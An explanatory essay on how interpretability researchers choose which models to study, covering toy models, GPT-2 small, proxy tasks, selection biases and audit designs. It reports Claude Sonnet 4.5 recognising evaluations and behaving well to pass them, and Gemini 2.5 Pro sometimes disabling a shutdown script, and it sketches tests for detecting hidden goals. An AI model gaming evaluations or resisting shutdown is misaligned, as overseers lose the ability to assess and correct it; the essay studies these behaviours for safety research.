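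A small real model such as GPT-2 small is a compromise because it learned from ordinary internet text but runs on modest hardware. Researchers also already understand some of its circuits, so they can check whether a new method finds them. Nanda's guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) suggests GPT-2 small for practising techniques such as activation patching. For research, it recommends Qwen3 as a default, partly because the family comes in a good range of sizes, which makes it easy to move to a larger model if the small one can't do the task. The guide also advises beginners to spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, which is practical only with models that run quickly.

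Others would go straight to the largest model available. A reader of *The Plan − 2024 Update* argued by analogy that if big cliffs matter more than small ones and climbing tools work better on them, people should test new equipment on big cliffs, even if no test climb reaches the top.

The climbing analogy works well for tools, but climbers know at once whether a rope has held, while a partial explanation of a large model can look convincing and be wrong. This policy therefore depends on having a task with a clear result. The analogy also depends on interpretability tools working better on larger models, which nobody in that discussion had shown.

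The largest current model may also differ from future ones. In the same discussion, Wentworth worried that findings about current networks could remain true but stop mattering. He gave the example of a move from models that simply continue a text to reasoning models that in effect simulate a society of people talking to each other, which would greatly change how the tokens relate to their real-world effects.

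A fourth policy is to spread the work across language, images, chess, biology and other domains, as the people who want more research on image models suggest. This makes more sense for the field than for one person. A researcher who divides six months among three domains has two months for each, and would spend much of that time learning the tools. A field with hundreds of researchers can have some working in each domain, and they will find out sooner if a method works only on text.

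A project can move from one of these policies to another. For example, a researcher could practise on GPT-2 small, develop an idea on a toy model and test it on a large one. The policies conflict mainly over where researchers should focus most of their time, and there is no good evidence on that because nobody has compared how much researchers learned per year under each policy.

### Choosing by practical payoff

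Google DeepMind's team proposed a different criterion in December 2025. It wants researchers to start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards this goal. Researchers would then choose which model to study based on the task.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented being under evaluation. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

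This direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but says it's important to check. The team also notes that people had theorised about such behaviour for years but barely observed it before 2025. A researcher restricted to GPT-2 small couldn't have studied it.

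The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now thinks it made serious mistakes by using reconstruction error to measure progress. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

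The team therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't examine the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, the researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. Once they stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its internals.

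The team limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, with at most one extension if no practical test of the idea has emerged by then. It allows work on toy models and GPT-2 small but requires a more convincing reason to use them, because they differ so much from the most capable models that a study may only uncover quirks.

One commenter on the team's post objected that planning for impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

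Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and that understanding why it works helps predict when it will fail. This matters because future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. He also thinks small models are worth understanding fully even if the method can't scale, because a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

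A commenter answered that nobody can hold all of a large AI system in their head, because the system has absorbed so much detail from the world. People might still aim for more reliable answers than simpler methods give, but the commenter didn't see why that should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic.

Another objection is that a measure can improve without anyone understanding more. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises combining interpretability tools with success on a chosen measure. Google DeepMind's team recognises this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a poor test but miss real deception.

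Basic findings have sometimes had unexpected uses. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. The discovery of register tokens improved vision transformers. People trying only to make AI safer in the next few years might not have funded either line of work.

Both sides argue from selected successes, and neither has counted the projects that failed. The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that a partial understanding can be enough to solve a real problem, but it doesn't show that such projects usually succeed. Choosing between the two approaches is therefore still a judgement about how soon results are needed and how much future systems will resemble current ones. Gao also wants objective measures of progress, so the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests.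 A researcher who prefers basic science can set a test and a deadline, as Google DeepMind does, and still pursue the same question.

### Errors in selecting what to study

Even with a good model, a researcher can choose examples that make it look easier to interpret than it is, for instance by studying whatever is easiest to see. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, in which case common methods of analysis exaggerate the simple ones.

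Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a network uses one simple and one complex feature equally, but the simple feature's activations vary ten times as widely. Variance is the square of this spread, so the simple feature accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. A researcher who keeps only the directions that explain the first 99% would conclude that the complex feature hardly matters, although the network uses it as much as the simple one.

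Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. The stored numbers look meaningless, but the computation is orderly. Researchers can test an explanation by removing the part it leaves unexplained. If the model then performs much worse, the explanation is missing something important, even if that part accounts for little of the variance.

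Google DeepMind's team suspects that this has happened across the field. It thinks networks have some interpretable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The successes so far come from studying the interpretable structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rules of thumb.

Researchers can also choose a behaviour by comparing models, to avoid studying only behaviours that already have names, such as picking the indirect object of a sentence. Nanda (2022) suggests running two toy models, one with an extra layer, on a lot of text and looking for the tokens that the deeper model predicts much better. Whatever those tokens have in common is the behaviour to explain, even if it has no name.

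In a project that Google DeepMind's team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin similarly compared, token by token, the predictions of an ordinary language model with those of a version trained to reason. The predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. They then let the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

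Reporting only the best neurons is another common error. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 feed-forward neurons. If 10% of them are clear, a researcher can choose ten examples from about 307. If only 1% are clear, there are still about 31 to choose from, and the ten examples could look just as good. A random sample of 50 neurons would contain about five clear ones if 10% of the layer is clear, but an average of only 0.5 if 1% is. For this reason, it is important that Zimmermann's study selected units at random.

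Gao acknowledges this limitation in his own work, writing that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits his team isolated. Researchers who study selected examples can at least report how often their method succeeded, as Lindsey's team did.

Finally, a researcher may generalise from one model family. Six Pythia models differ in size but share an architecture and training data, so they are closer to one test of a general claim than to six. Results could differ considerably in another family. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, changing the single most influential head altered 43% to 63% of answers in models with standard multi-head attention, but 20% in models whose heads share keys and values. Most published circuit studies are of models with the standard design, while many newer models use the shared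 one.

That result seems to contradict Venkatesh's finding that circuits are more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, though the two studies may have removed different things. Either way, a claim about "language models" needs evidence from at least two model families, and the researcher should choose the second before seeing the results from the first. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) still lists the generalisation of circuits across models as a direction for future research.

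### A general law of how features form

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether rare features share neurons more often than common ones, and whether widening a network reduces the sharing. The best choice is to train a series of small networks for the purpose, because the researcher can then control the factors that might affect the answer. Training every combination of two kinds of data, four widths and three random seeds takes 24 networks, which is practical only if each is small.

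The series should include both images and text, since a law that holds only for text isn't general. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth similarly recommends training networks on data from the physical world, ideally images or video, working out how they represent it, and repeating this with several architectures and datasets to see what stays the same.

A researcher can plant features in the training data so that the right answer is known. For example, a small symbol could appear in some of the pictures and an invented phrase in some of the text, at rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The symbol should determine the picture's category, and the phrase should determine the word that follows it, because otherwise training would not favor representing them. The researcher then checks how many other features share the neurons that respond to each planted feature.

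If the law holds in both series, the next step is to test it on a family of larger models that the researcher didn't train. Gemma 3 would be convenient because sparse autoencoders already exist for five sizes. These models would have no planted features, so the researcher would have to estimate how common natural features are in text.

A reader of Wentworth's post reasonably warned against deriving a general theory from a few examples, and suggested studying particular concepts in detail first. If the planted features behave differently from natural ones of the same frequency, the law is probably too simple.

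Evidence supports using controlled series of models, because differences in size, data and architecture have confounded many earlier comparisons. Expecting laws found in such small networks to hold in models thousands of times larger is a judgement.

### A tool for the most capable models

A researcher who wants a tool that finds hidden goals in the most capable language models should build the first version on a small model, where mistakes waste little time or money. The researcher should then move to larger models within weeks, because a tool that works only on small models doesn't achieve that aim.

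The test could use models of three sizes from one family, with ten hidden goals trained into copies of each. Someone other than the researcher should choose the goals. The researcher would then compare the tool with simple methods, such as asking the model questions, reading its reasoning, or starting its answer with "My secret goal is" and letting it continue.

In a hypothetical result, the tool finds nine of the ten goals in the small model, seven in the medium one and four in the large one, while the simple methods find five each time. The tool finds more goals overall, 20 against 15, but its decline with model size matters more, and on the large model it already does worse than the simple methods. A researcher who had tested only the small model would have recommended the tool without seeing this decline.

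Goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones, so the researcher should also test the tool on naturally occurring behaviour in the largest model whose internals they can access, and in a second model family. Image models are a poor choice for this project unless they make it much easier to measure the tool's errors.

There is good evidence for comparing new tools with simple methods, since sparse autoencoders fell short of several expectations when researchers finally made that comparison. How soon to move to large models is more a matter of judgement and depends on how much computing power the researcher has.

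### An audit of one deployed system

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of a general practitioner who uses an AI system to help with diagnosis. If doctors suspected that such a system recommended urgent heart tests too rarely for women with chest pain, an auditor would have to study that system. A smaller model might not have the fault, or might have it for a different reason, so it would be useful only for rehearsing the methods.

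The auditor can reduce the task. The audit should cover one recommendation for one kind of complaint, rather than explain how the system diagnoses illness. The auditor could take a random sample of 200 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and run each one twice, changing only the patient's sex. A changed recommendation isn't automatically a fault, since sex can be medically relevant. The auditor can use the confirmed diagnoses to check whether the system misses more heart disease in women than in men.

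This test needs no access to the model's internals, and it may be enough to explain the difference. If it isn't, the auditor can read the system's stated reasons, but only as a source of ideas. The Oxford agenda cites research showing that a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable account of what happens inside it, so the system might rely on the patient's sex without ever mentioning it.

The auditor could then use activation patching, copying activations from the male version of a case into the female version, one layer at a time, to see where the recommendation changes. If it changes when the auditor copies only the activations at the word "woman", the system is using the patient's sex directly. This is easy to check if the case notes are otherwise identical. The vendor would have to provide access to the model's internals. Without it, an auditor can establish that the fault exists but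 not much about its cause.

Gemini's shutdown behaviour gives some support to the advice to start with simple tests, though it is a single example from one company. The advice to audit the deployed model itself is better supported, because models of different sizes and designs can do the same task in different ways. For the same reason, the auditor should repeat the audit whenever the vendor replaces the model, even if the new version gives the same recommendations.
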